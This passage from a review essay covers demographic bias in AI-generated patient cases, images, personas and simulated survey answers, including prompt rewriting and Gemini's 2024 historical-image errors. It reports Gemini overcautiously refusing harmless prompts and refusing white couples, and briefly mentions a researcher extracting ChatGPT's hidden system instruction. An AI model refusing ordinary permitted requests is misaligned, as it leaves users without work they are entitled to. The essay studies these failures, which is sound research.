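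That fixes the shares but not what the model writes about each person. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), the researchers themselves set the race, gender identity, income and relationship status of simulated people, then had four models fill in a depression questionnaire for them. For every group with national survey data, the scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale.

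### The dispute over accurate stereotypes

If some differences between groups are real, some beliefs about groups must be roughly right, but psychologists have argued for decades about how many. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, argue that psychologists should measure whether stereotypes are accurate, and that many have simply assumed they are false. They use "stereotype" for any belief about a group, including an estimated percentage. In the studies they review, people's beliefs about racial groups and about men and women often correlate strongly with census figures and similar records, although beliefs about national character mostly don't. They also argue that a group average is a rational first guess about a stranger, as long as people revise it when they learn more.

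Bian and Cimpian (2017), in *Are stereotypes accurate?*, reply that stereotypes are often generics, such as "women are nurturing", rather than estimates, so they don't state a percentage that could be checked against a census. Other critics object to the records used to check stereotypes, since a figure for income or arrests may reflect discrimination as well as characteristics of the group. An accurate figure also doesn't explain why the groups differ.

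Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a stereotype. Jussim and colleagues' definition includes "About 31% of patients are Black", but the narrower definition excludes it because the statement makes no claim about Black people generally.

A high correlation between real and generated shares doesn't rule out exaggeration, as with the straight-line fit between training data and pictures. Suppose women are 10%, 30% and 60% of the patients with three diseases, and a model's cases show 1%, 20% and 95%. The correlation is 0.98, yet the last figure is 35 points too high. Defenders of stereotype accuracy usually check the size of the errors as well, and the sarcoidosis cases fail that test, even though the risk of sarcoidosis really does differ between groups.

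Someone inventing a large set of patients can use an accurate average to decide how many should belong to each group, but the average doesn't determine which group a single patient should belong to. If 31% of patients with a disease are Black, a Black patient and a white patient are both realistic. A teacher may also have good reason to show more patients from the rarer groups, so that students learn to recognise the disease in everybody. The average doesn't justify choosing the same group every time, or giving a patient other traits that people associate with that group.

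A real difference between groups does not justify overlooking what is known about the patient. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat and changed only the patient's race and gender. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis, infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. The researchers had chosen cases in which the expected list of diagnoses was the same for every group.

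### Pictures of patients and staff

Image generators also make the opposite mistake and erase real differences. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (2025), Wiegand, Jung and colleagues had 12 people rate 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases. Adobe Firefly and Meta Imagine drew both men and women with prostate cancer and with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Some transgender people get these diseases, but far too few to explain the pictures. Wiegand and colleagues suspect the developers' attempts to balance men and women caused the error. White people made up 28% of Meta's patients and 87% of Adobe's, compared with 20% in the pooled patient data.

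In a small test reported in *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (van Kolfschooten and Pilottin, 2024), Midjourney and DALL-E 3 drew every nurse as a woman, typically comforting a patient. The prompt "critical care nurse" instead produced a man doing more technical work.

Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, examined 4,400 AI-generated pictures of anaesthesia, pain and intensive care staff from mid-2025. Men made up 68.5% of the people shown. Women were 2% of the heads of anaesthesia departments in DALL-E 3's pictures and 56% in Midjourney's. The study had no workforce figures to compare these with. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* compared pictures of critical care doctors from three generators with real American doctors. None of the generators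 matched the real doctors, although the raters often disagreed about the pictures of adult specialists.

### What a student might learn

A student who has seen sarcoidosis almost only in Black women may suspect it too readily in them and too late in a white man. A student whose heart failure patients were nearly all men may be slower to recognise it in a woman. Zack et al. and Krieger et al. both raise these risks, but neither study tested students.

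Experts who check the cases are unlikely to notice the problem, because each case can be plausible by itself. Expert review was the main method in 56 of the 72 studies that Zouakia and colleagues collected, while only four tested statistically for bias. In 29 studies, the model produced ten outputs or fewer. With ten patients, the margin of error for a group's share can be over 30 percentage points.

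Nobody appears to have measured whether skewed cases from a language model change how students diagnose real patients. The student outcomes in the review are mostly exam results, question difficulty and satisfaction, and Docking and colleagues list effects on clinical decisions as a subject for future research. The closest evidence that van Kolfschooten and Pilottin cite is a 2018 study of gender-biased pictures from anatomy textbooks, which did not test diagnosis. It found that the pictures affected students' implicit attitudes to gender, which tests infer from indirect responses, but not the attitudes they stated openly.

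## Gemini's historical images and the rewriting of prompts

Wiegand and colleagues suspected, but could not confirm, that men appeared in pictures of eclampsia patients because developers had tried to balance men and women. In February 2024, Google confirmed that a similar attempt to show a range of people had led its chatbot Gemini to draw people of colour as German soldiers of the Second World War. OpenAI had begun diversifying the people in its pictures in 2022, and its methods help explain Google's mistake.

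### Extra words in DALL-E 2

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. The system applied it when a prompt described a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement gave no starting figure, so the share of users who said this could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

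OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, but a user named Andy Baio figured it out the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The obvious explanation is that the system added a word to the end of some prompts, and the image model wrote that word on the sign.

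Offert and Phan object that OpenAI added hidden words to its users' prompts and left the model unchanged. They argue that the model drew mostly white people because it accurately reproduced a visual culture that white people have long dominated, not because it made a statistical error. The added words, in their view, concealed this.

### How a system rewrites a prompt

In prompt rewriting, a system alters the user's prompt before passing it to the image model. DALL-E 2 apparently added single words. In DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released inside ChatGPT in 2023, a language model writes a whole new prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that most of the people in pictures from an early trial were white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to specify more diverse people.

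The system passes the user's request to a language model together with the developer's instructions, which the user doesn't see. The language model writes a longer prompt that follows those instructions, and the image model draws a picture from the new prompt alone. The table shows two invented examples in which the hidden instruction is "If the prompt does not give a person's race and gender, choose them at random."

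| User's prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|
| a doctor | A South Asian woman in her fifties, wearing a white coat, listens to a patient's chest in a bright clinic |
| a German soldier in 1943 | A young Black woman in a grey German army uniform stands on a snowy road in 1943 |

Neither prompt mentions race or gender, so the instruction applies to both. Many doctors are South Asian women, so a picture of one fits the doctor prompt. In the soldier prompt, the army and the date already imply that the soldier is almost certainly a white man. A rule that only checks whether a prompt mentions race or gender can't detect this. The system would also have to take into account who served in that army.

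Choosing ancestry and gender at random makes a mistake almost certain when all the soldiers in a set should be white men. If the system picks one of five ancestries and one of two genders with equal probability, it will specify a white man 10% of the time (1/5 × 1/2). In a set of four soldiers, the chance that all are white men is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance that none are is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

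ChatGPT seems to have had such an instruction for a while. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the researcher Derek Leben extracted it from the system in December 2023. It called for each description to include a gender and an ancestry, with "EQUAL probability" for the different ancestries, and was gone by January 2024.

A rewriter can also assign ancestry to each person separately, even when they are related. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, recorded how DALL-E 3 rewrote the prompt "a family" in January 2025. The rewritten prompt described an East Asian mother and a white father with a Black teenage daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. Such a family could exist through adoption, but it is an odd one to describe by default.

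OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases of its own and go against a user's wishes. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. In OpenAI's tests, the system followed the company's guidelines more often when a second language model revised the prompt again, scoring 75 to 77, compared with 64 without the second revision. OpenAI launched the version without the second revision, citing speed and user experience.

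That version could also miss prompts it was meant to diversify. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL-E 3 that spring. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt described a "diverse group", and slightly under half of the 20 pictures showed some diversity. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity, and the pictures generally showed little. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the addition.

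### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google enabled the Gemini app to generate images of people, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were posting pictures that they considered absurd or offensive. A former Google employee posted results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" that showed mostly or only people of colour. Another user asked for a German soldier in 1943. Gemini refused at first, but when the user misspelled "soldier", it returned several people of colour in German uniforms, according to a New York Times article in the Bangkok Post. Gemini also drew Chinese and Black couples on request but refused to draw white ones.

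Journalists reproduced some of these results. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and got what looked like three women of colour and an Asian American man, although the first woman in the Senate, who was white, did not serve until 1922. A colleague who asked for a German soldier got what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. However, Robertson's request for the Founding Fathers produced almost exclusively white men, and "an American woman" produced at least two women who looked white. The system was less consistent than the most widely shared posts suggested, unless Google had already begun changing it.

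Google said on 21 February that Gemini was "missing the mark" with historical pictures, and the next day it paused all pictures of people. On 23 February its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that someone who asks for football players may well want to see a range of people, but that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for. Google's tuning to show a range "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Together, these two faults account for the soldiers and the missing white couples.

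Raghavan wrote of "tuning" but did not mention prompt rewriting. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that Gemini rewrote prompts to make the pictures more diverse. That is plausible, since ChatGPT was already rewriting prompts for this purpose, but "tuning" can also mean changes to a model's training.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the bias "completely unacceptable" in a letter to staff quoted by Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported that cofounder Sergey Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing. Trying a handful of historical prompts before launch would probably have exposed the problem.

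In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, using a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google said it had improved its tests and product principles, but it didn't explain how the new system would choose a person's race or gender when a prompt didn't specify them.

Google's image models have since become much less likely to refuse prompts. In March 2026, Imagen 4 produced a picture for all 8,960 prompts that Urman and colleagues submitted. DALL-E 3, which they tested in January 2025, refused 72% of requests about politics in China but fewer than 17% of those about politics in English-speaking countries.

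### Accuracy, range and consent

One response to the episode was that pictures should match the facts. The best argument for this is that inaccurate pictures can hide past racism. Robertson points out that showing women of colour as nineteenth-century senators erases the discrimination that kept them out of the Senate. The Week's *Artificial history* likewise argues that Google's pictures erased real historical crimes. Race was central to what Nazi Germany did, so showing its army as racially mixed misrepresents the regime. People who want the history of racism to be remembered therefore have a particular reason to insist on accuracy.

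Others defend showing a range of people when a prompt leaves race and gender open. Platformer notes that a chatbot often has no information about who is using it or whom that person expects to see, so showing several kinds of people raises the chance that one picture will suit. Leaving the prompt alone isn't neutral, because the skews of the training data then determine who appears. Baum and Villasenor generated 20 pictures of "a successful person", and every one showed someone who looked like a young white man. The rewritten prompts didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age, so those traits came from the image model.

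A third view is that silently changing a prompt wrongs the user, whatever the purpose. A user made this complaint in July 2022 in *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. People who have worked out precise wording to get a particular result lose control of it if the system adds words without their consent. There is some evidence that rewriting makes such results harder to get. Popular AI cites a study of 1,891 people, some of whom tried to reproduce a target picture. Automatic rewriting wiped out 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 on that task. The figure covers all kinds of rewriting, so it doesn't show the effect of adding diversity.

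Even without rewriting, the image model has to give the person some appearance, and users don't consent to its defaults either. But rewriting also replaces the user's words, and someone who sees only the picture can't tell what the system changed. Showing users the new prompt and letting them edit it would answer most of this objection. It would not satisfy those who care about accuracy, because knowing how a false picture of the German army was produced doesn't make it accurate.

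The dispute over whether images should be accurate or show a range of people depends on whether a prompt refers to an actual population. When it clearly does, the two sides largely agree. Raghavan defended showing a range of football players but wanted historical scenes to be accurate. Robertson quotes a user who had posted the images of German soldiers and still thought portraying diversity was good in certain cases. Baum and Villasenor, who criticise the lack of diversity in DALL-E 3's images, want street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo to reflect the people who live there.

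The disagreement is mostly about prompts that can be read in more than one way. "A doctor" might mean one of today's American doctors, which would make workforce statistics a reasonable target. It might also mean anyone who could be a doctor, and no statistic can determine who that should be. Fortune reported that the figures Gemini drew as people of colour included the pope. "The pope" refers to one man, but "a pope" could mean any pope in history or an imaginary future one.

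Even when a prompt refers to a real population, one picture can reveal an error only if that population hardly varies. A picture of a Black woman is clearly wrong for the prompt "a German soldier in 1943", but a picture of a woman of any race is plausible for "an American woman".

### Testing whether a model recognises real differences

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that the Gemini episode reflects a wider problem in how researchers define fairness. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. A model that ignored race and gender could get a perfect score on such tests. Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it.

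The benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer depends on the group, and in the other half the groups should be treated the same. Four sets are about facts. One question asks whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews or to Presbyterians, and under American law it may restrict the search to Reform Jews. The other four sets are about values, with questions such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

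They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness measures how often the model is right to see a difference:

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *F*),

where *A* is the number of real differences it identifies correctly and *F* is the number of times it picks a group when there is no difference.

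Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions where there is a real difference between groups and 1,000 where there is none. If it picks the right group in 700 of the first set and wrongly picks a group in 300 of the second, it scores 0.70 on both measures. A more cautious version, with 400 right picks in the first set and 100 wrong ones in the second, would score 400/500 = 0.80 for contextual awareness but only 0.40 for difference awareness. A model that always picked the right group in the first set and always picked a group in the second would score 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one-third on both.

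Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two widely used fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then added standard debiasing instructions, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither women nor men were. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum in the United States. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions made models more willing to grant asylum to one group instead of denying it to both. Encouraging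 the models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so no general instruction seems able to make a model recognize when a difference matters.

The score drops were larger for the questions about values, where an answer marked wrong can reflect a different opinion. One set, for example, is based on the view that employers should make extra efforts to recruit some underrepresented groups. The drops on factual questions are better evidence that debiasing can make a model less accurate. They are also closest to the Gemini case, although the test covers text, not pictures.

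### Replacing one skew with another

Overcorrection happens when an attempt to remove a skew produces a new one. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) ran five image models with a neutral prompt for each of five occupations, then again with an explicit request for diversity. They generated ten pictures each time, and four people labelled them. The table gives some of the results. The shares of white people are calculated only among people the labellers classed as Asian, Black or white.

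| Model and occupation | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity requested | White, neutral prompt | White, diversity requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 Image, CEO | 0% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Grok-2 Image, software engineer | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| SDXL Turbo, teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
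| FLUX.1-dev, CEO | 56% | 33% | 100% | 60% |

With only ten pictures in each set, the changes for FLUX.1-dev might be due to chance, at least for gender, but a change from no women to only women cannot be. SDXL Turbo's teachers went from all white to all Asian, and its nurses from all white to all Black, so neither set became more varied. The cause may be the same as with the invented patients, whom the models wrote one at a time. A single portrait can't be diverse, so the closest a model can come is to draw someone from a group it associates with the word "diverse". The text models in van der Linden and colleagues' audit, which included Gemini 2.5, also reversed the real majority in some occupations, though nobody has traced those reversals to a diversity instruction.

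A more elaborate rewrite can remove stereotyped details, but some local character is lost too. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, used GPT-4o to rewrite 100 prompts for three image generators. They also used it to check the resulting pictures against a list of possible stereotypes in features such as clothing, props and skin tone. The share of listed items that GPT-4o flagged fell from 36% to 14% for nationalities, from 35% to 11% for occupations and from 37% to 18% for adjectives such as "rude". Two of the researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with about 88% of them. Still, GPT-4o was labelling pictures made from its own prompts, which may have made the results look better than they were.

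The prompt "a photo of a Bangladeshi person" produced pictures of markets and rural scenes. After GPT-4o rewrote it to describe a confident, smartly dressed person in a city, the pictures showed skylines and offices. Bangladesh has both cities and villages, so the rewrite may have replaced one partial view with another. Rewriting prompts also left some skews in place, with every dietitian still looking female and every furious person male. Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people, who said they valued diversity but often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had expected.

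### Stereotypes that come from the rewriting

Urman and colleagues tested whether prompt rewriting in commercial image generators adds stereotypes of its own. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each one without a location and then with 31 combinations of language and place. They tested DALL-E 3 and, in spring 2026, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. In all three systems, the rewritten prompts for the United States were the most similar to those with no location, which is another example of markedness, with the United States as the assumed default.

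The researchers also measured flattening, meaning that the rewriter adds the same few words to prompts on unrelated subjects. Their score averages the share of added words that are distinctive to a place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts. The rewriter put snow-dusted buildings behind a Finnish lawyer, a koala in front of an Australian politician and pyramids behind an Egyptian runner.

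To find out whether these words changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They used GPT Image 1.5's rewrites for the United States, Britain, Australia and India. A separate program wrote descriptions of the pictures, and the flattening score of those descriptions rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2-dev. Kangaroos became a distinctive feature of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts.

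This is strong evidence that rewriting can cause stereotyped pictures, at least for English prompts and this one rewriter. The study measured national clichés, not the race or gender of the people shown. But in one of its examples, Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a man in shorts and a long-haired woman in a white sundress, which suggests that rewriting can add gender defaults too. Urman and colleagues propose using the same method to study gendered occupations.

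### What providers disclose

All three systems in that study return the rewritten prompt to software developers who use them through a programming interface. People who use the ordinary websites don't see it and typically can't turn rewriting off. GPT Image 1.5 also lets developers choose which language model does the rewriting. Elon Musk's company xAI still rewrites prompts, but since about March 2026 it has left the field that used to contain the new text empty.

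Even when users can see a rewritten prompt, it shows which words the system added but not the instruction behind them, which is why Leben had to extract the rule about equal probability. It also doesn't show the image model's own defaults. Baum and Villasenor's rewritten prompts for "a successful person" didn't mention race or gender, yet all 20 pictures showed people who appeared to be white men.

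Newer systems may make it harder to trace how a depicted person's appearance was determined. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the language model, which could determine a person's appearance without describing it in text. According to Popular AI, the addendum also states that the system should follow users' explicit preferences and that its demographic choices may not match particular populations.

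Current systems don't reliably produce a range of people in response to open prompts, whatever they do to those prompts. In Balestri's audit, almost all the people pictured were white.

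## Personas and survey answers written for a named identity

Some prompts specify a person's race and gender, such as "a Black woman" instead of "a doctor". Designers use these prompts to generate personas, and some social scientists use them to generate stand-ins for survey respondents. The user decides how often each group appears, so any stereotype is in what the model invents about the person.

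### Words that set a group apart

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, looked for these stereotypes without listing them in advance. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with instructions such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They used six prompts for each of the 15 combinations of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders, and collected 15 personas per prompt from each model, for a total of 2,700.

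The method relies on markedness, here the tendency of American English text to mention race and gender mainly when someone is not white or not a man. Cheng and colleagues therefore took white people and men as the defaults and searched for words that were significantly more common in another group's personas than in the default group's.

Suppose "strength" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about Black people and 10 times in 10,000 words about white people. The difference in log-odds is

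ln(40/9,960) − ln(10/9,990) = 1.39.

Its standard error is about √(1/40 + 1/10) = 0.35. Dividing by this standard error gives a z-score of 3.9, well above the usual threshold of 1.96, so "strength" counts as a distinguishing word. With counts of 4 and 1, the ratio would be the same but the z-score would be only 1.2. The full method also adds extra occurrences to each count, in proportion to how common the word is in the rest of the personas, which keeps rare words from producing extreme ratios. To distinguish Black women, a word has to pass the test against both white personas and men's personas.

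The table gives some of the words that distinguished GPT-4's personas.

| Group named in the prompt | Distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles |
| Black | strength, strong, powerful, community, resilience |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, smooth, delicate, heritage |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, flowing, culture |
| Latino or Latina | vibrant, passionate, dancing, family, proud |
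| Man | beard, muscular, broad, sports, jeans |
| Woman | delicate, beauty, grace, curves, modest |
| Non-binary person | identity, norms, expectations, pronouns, androgynous |

A test applied to thousands of words will pass some by chance, so a single word near the bottom of the list of words that passed is weak evidence. Two other statistical methods picked out many of the same top words, which makes the overall pattern more reliable.

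The prompts mentioned only race and gender, but that doesn't explain why the personas dwell on them, because prompts of exactly the same form produced plainer descriptions of white men. GPT-4's white man has light blue eyes and pale skin that sometimes burns, so his ancestry is only a detail of his appearance. Ancestry is central to its description of an Asian woman, whose eyes "hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry".

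### Personas written by people

To find out whether people do the same, Cheng and colleagues used texts that Kambhatla and colleagues had collected in 2022 from Black and white Americans. The participants described themselves and an imagined self of the other race. Cheng and colleagues counted how many words in each text appeared on published lists of stereotypes about Black and white people. The models' personas contained more of these words than the human texts did.

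The fairest comparison is with the imagined descriptions, because their writers, like the models, had been assigned a race. These writers stereotyped too, and imagined Black self-descriptions contained the most stereotypes of the four kinds of human text.

However, a count based on the word lists would overlook much of what the log-odds test found, because the lists don't contain "resilience" or "heritage". People used a broad range of the listed words, while the models used only flattering ones such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 used more words from the Black list for white personas than for Black ones.

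*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compared gender stereotyping in models and people, using a standardised scale in English. Americans scored 0.98, Gemini scored 0.80, and Claude and GPT scored at or above the human level. Gemini also used a narrower range of answers, which might account for part of its lower score.

### Praise as a stereotype

Almost all the distinguishing words were neutral or complimentary, so a filter for insults would have passed nearly all the personas. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93.

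Compliments can still essentialise a group. In this set, "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. A real Black woman may well describe herself as strong, and one persona that does so is unremarkable, but the pattern across the set ties the trait to the group, much as the generic "women are nurturing" does. Resilience also implies something to withstand, so a model that keeps attributing it to Black women presents hardship as a normal part of being one. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health, though that research concerns the expectations people live with and did not test the effect of reading generated personas.

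Some of the praise seems designed to contradict a stereotype. In GPT-3.5's output, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues explain the problem using the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers are expected to mention only what is relevant. Someone who introduces one colleague as "an engineer" and another as "an independent woman engineer" suggests that a woman's independence is worth remarking on. Using the word for everyone or for nobody would avoid the implication.

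These compliments may be a by-product of training against offensive text. The closest criterion to stereotyping in OpenAI's published rating guide was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". Raters applying it would have had no reason to mark down "strong" or "vibrant". This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it trained the models in the study. Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, saw a similar effect in more than 10,000 completions from one model. Its answers about minority groups stressed diversity and equity so heavily that these themes crowded out other characteristics.

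Later models also showed this positive tone. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), texts about Black people had the most positive median sentiment of any ethnic group for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, though some gaps were small.

Models can also rate a group higher on one trait and lower on another. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models rate people in texts with different names. With Asian names, 17 models gave higher ratings for intelligence, but 18 gave lower ratings for confidence and sociability. Törnberg compares this with the "bamboo ceiling", the barrier that keeps Asian Americans out of leadership even when they are regarded as competent. An audit that measured only intelligence would have recorded a bias in favour of Asian people.

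Cheng and colleagues suggest studying whether models should decline to write personas of demographic groups at all. Refusing would prevent these descriptions, but it could also lead to complaints, as Gemini's refusal to draw white couples did.

### Models in place of survey respondents

Stereotypes in personas mislead design teams, but in survey answers they can misstate what a whole group thinks. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which examines simulated respondents, counts this misstatement as a representational harm.

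Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, compared simulated respondents with 3,200 people in the United States. They covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, a combination of the two, age or disability. In summer 2023, they ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They instructed each model to "Speak from the perspective of" someone with the identity "living in America", and collected 100 answers per identity and question.

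One question was what it is like to have that identity in American society. Others were about political opinions on subjects such as immigration, or whether a message was offensive. All the answers were free text.

The human sample included members of each group, who answered for themselves, and outsiders, who answered as they imagined a member would. Wang and colleagues could therefore test whether a model's answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'. For one measure, a program converted the answers into lists of numbers, found the member's answer and the outsider's imitation closest to each model answer, and compared the average distances. With six measures and four models, they made 24 comparisons per question.

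On what life is like in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for a white person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On the two political questions, the models resembled outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. The models showed no such effect when judging messages, where the identity made little difference to the answers.

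The comparisons reuse the same answers, so they are not 24 independent confirmations. The pattern is still fairly clear for some identities and absent for others. This difference doesn't match majority or minority status, since white people had the most lopsided result.

When asked to answer as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 gave an opinion on immigration that reflected an outsider's idea of the group. It began with "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Impaired vision has little to do with immigration policy, but it was the only thing the prompt specified about the speaker. Wang and colleagues connect such answers to a long history of others speaking for disabled people, for example in research that used blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people.

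### Less variety than real people

For every group, 100 answers from a model were also less varied than 100 answers from people on nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. In answers about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. One human participant described misconceptions about pronouns and about who "qualifies" as non-binary, and another used both "he" and "they".

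Part of the measured gap may come from how the answers were classified. People placed their own answers in the five categories, while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers and might have favoured some categories. But the text-based measures don't depend on this classification and lead to the same conclusion.

An average can hide this fault. If half of a group would choose 2 on a five-point scale and half would choose 4, a model that always chooses 3 has the right average but gives an answer that no one in the group would choose. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites evidence that simulated respondents can come close to real averages while misstating the spread of answers and how answers to different questions are correlated. Some researchers have therefore reported success in replicating surveys with the same kind of tool that Wang and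 colleagues found inadequate.

### Training text with unnamed authors

Wang and colleagues attribute the model's resemblance to outsiders to its training text, which rarely identifies who wrote it. Suppose members of a group write 1,000 posts about immigration and mention their identity in 20 of them, while outsiders write 30 posts on the subject that mention the group. Outsiders then wrote 60% of the 50 posts that connect the group's name with immigration. The model can learn about immigration from the members' other 980 posts, but not what members think of it.

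The 20 posts by members aren't typical either. People tend to mention an identity when it bears on their point, so those posts will be about the identity more often than the other 980. A model that learned from them perfectly would still exaggerate how much members talk about being members. Similarly, captions that name a mechanic's gender are an unrepresentative sample of captions about mechanics.

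This account also explains the result for white people. They seldom mention being white, so the phrase "a white person" comes largely from others. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision differ in that outsiders discuss them a great deal.

For the loss of variety, Wang and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimises. They argue that it rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This is not quite right. Suppose 70% of a group's texts express opinion A and 30% express opinion B. If the model gives A a probability of *q*, its average loss is

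−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The loss is 0.61 when *q* is 0.7, which matches the texts, and 1.39 when *q* is 0.99. Training therefore penalises a model for dropping the minority opinion.

Something else must narrow the answers, and the earlier experiments with letters and coin tosses suggest post-training. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested had some form of it. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's post-training left out only the moralising examples, so its results can't rule out post-training as a cause. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) calls the result mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on the dominant patterns in its training data and weakens, distorts or drops the others. The training text could also contribute, because posts that name an identity probably cover a narrower range than everything the group writes.

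### Which groups come out more alike

Models that understate the variety within every group may do so more for some groups than for others. Psychologists have long studied this tendency in people, who generally see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Some research suggests that a group's status matters more than whether the person judging it belongs to it, so that even members of a low-status group may see it as more uniform than a high-status one. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for this homogeneity bias in GPT-3.5.

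They asked for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as a biography or a funny story, about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. With 500 texts for each combination, they had 52,000 in total. A separate language model, BERT, converted every text into a list of numbers, or vector. Lee and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of texts written for the same prompt:

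similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

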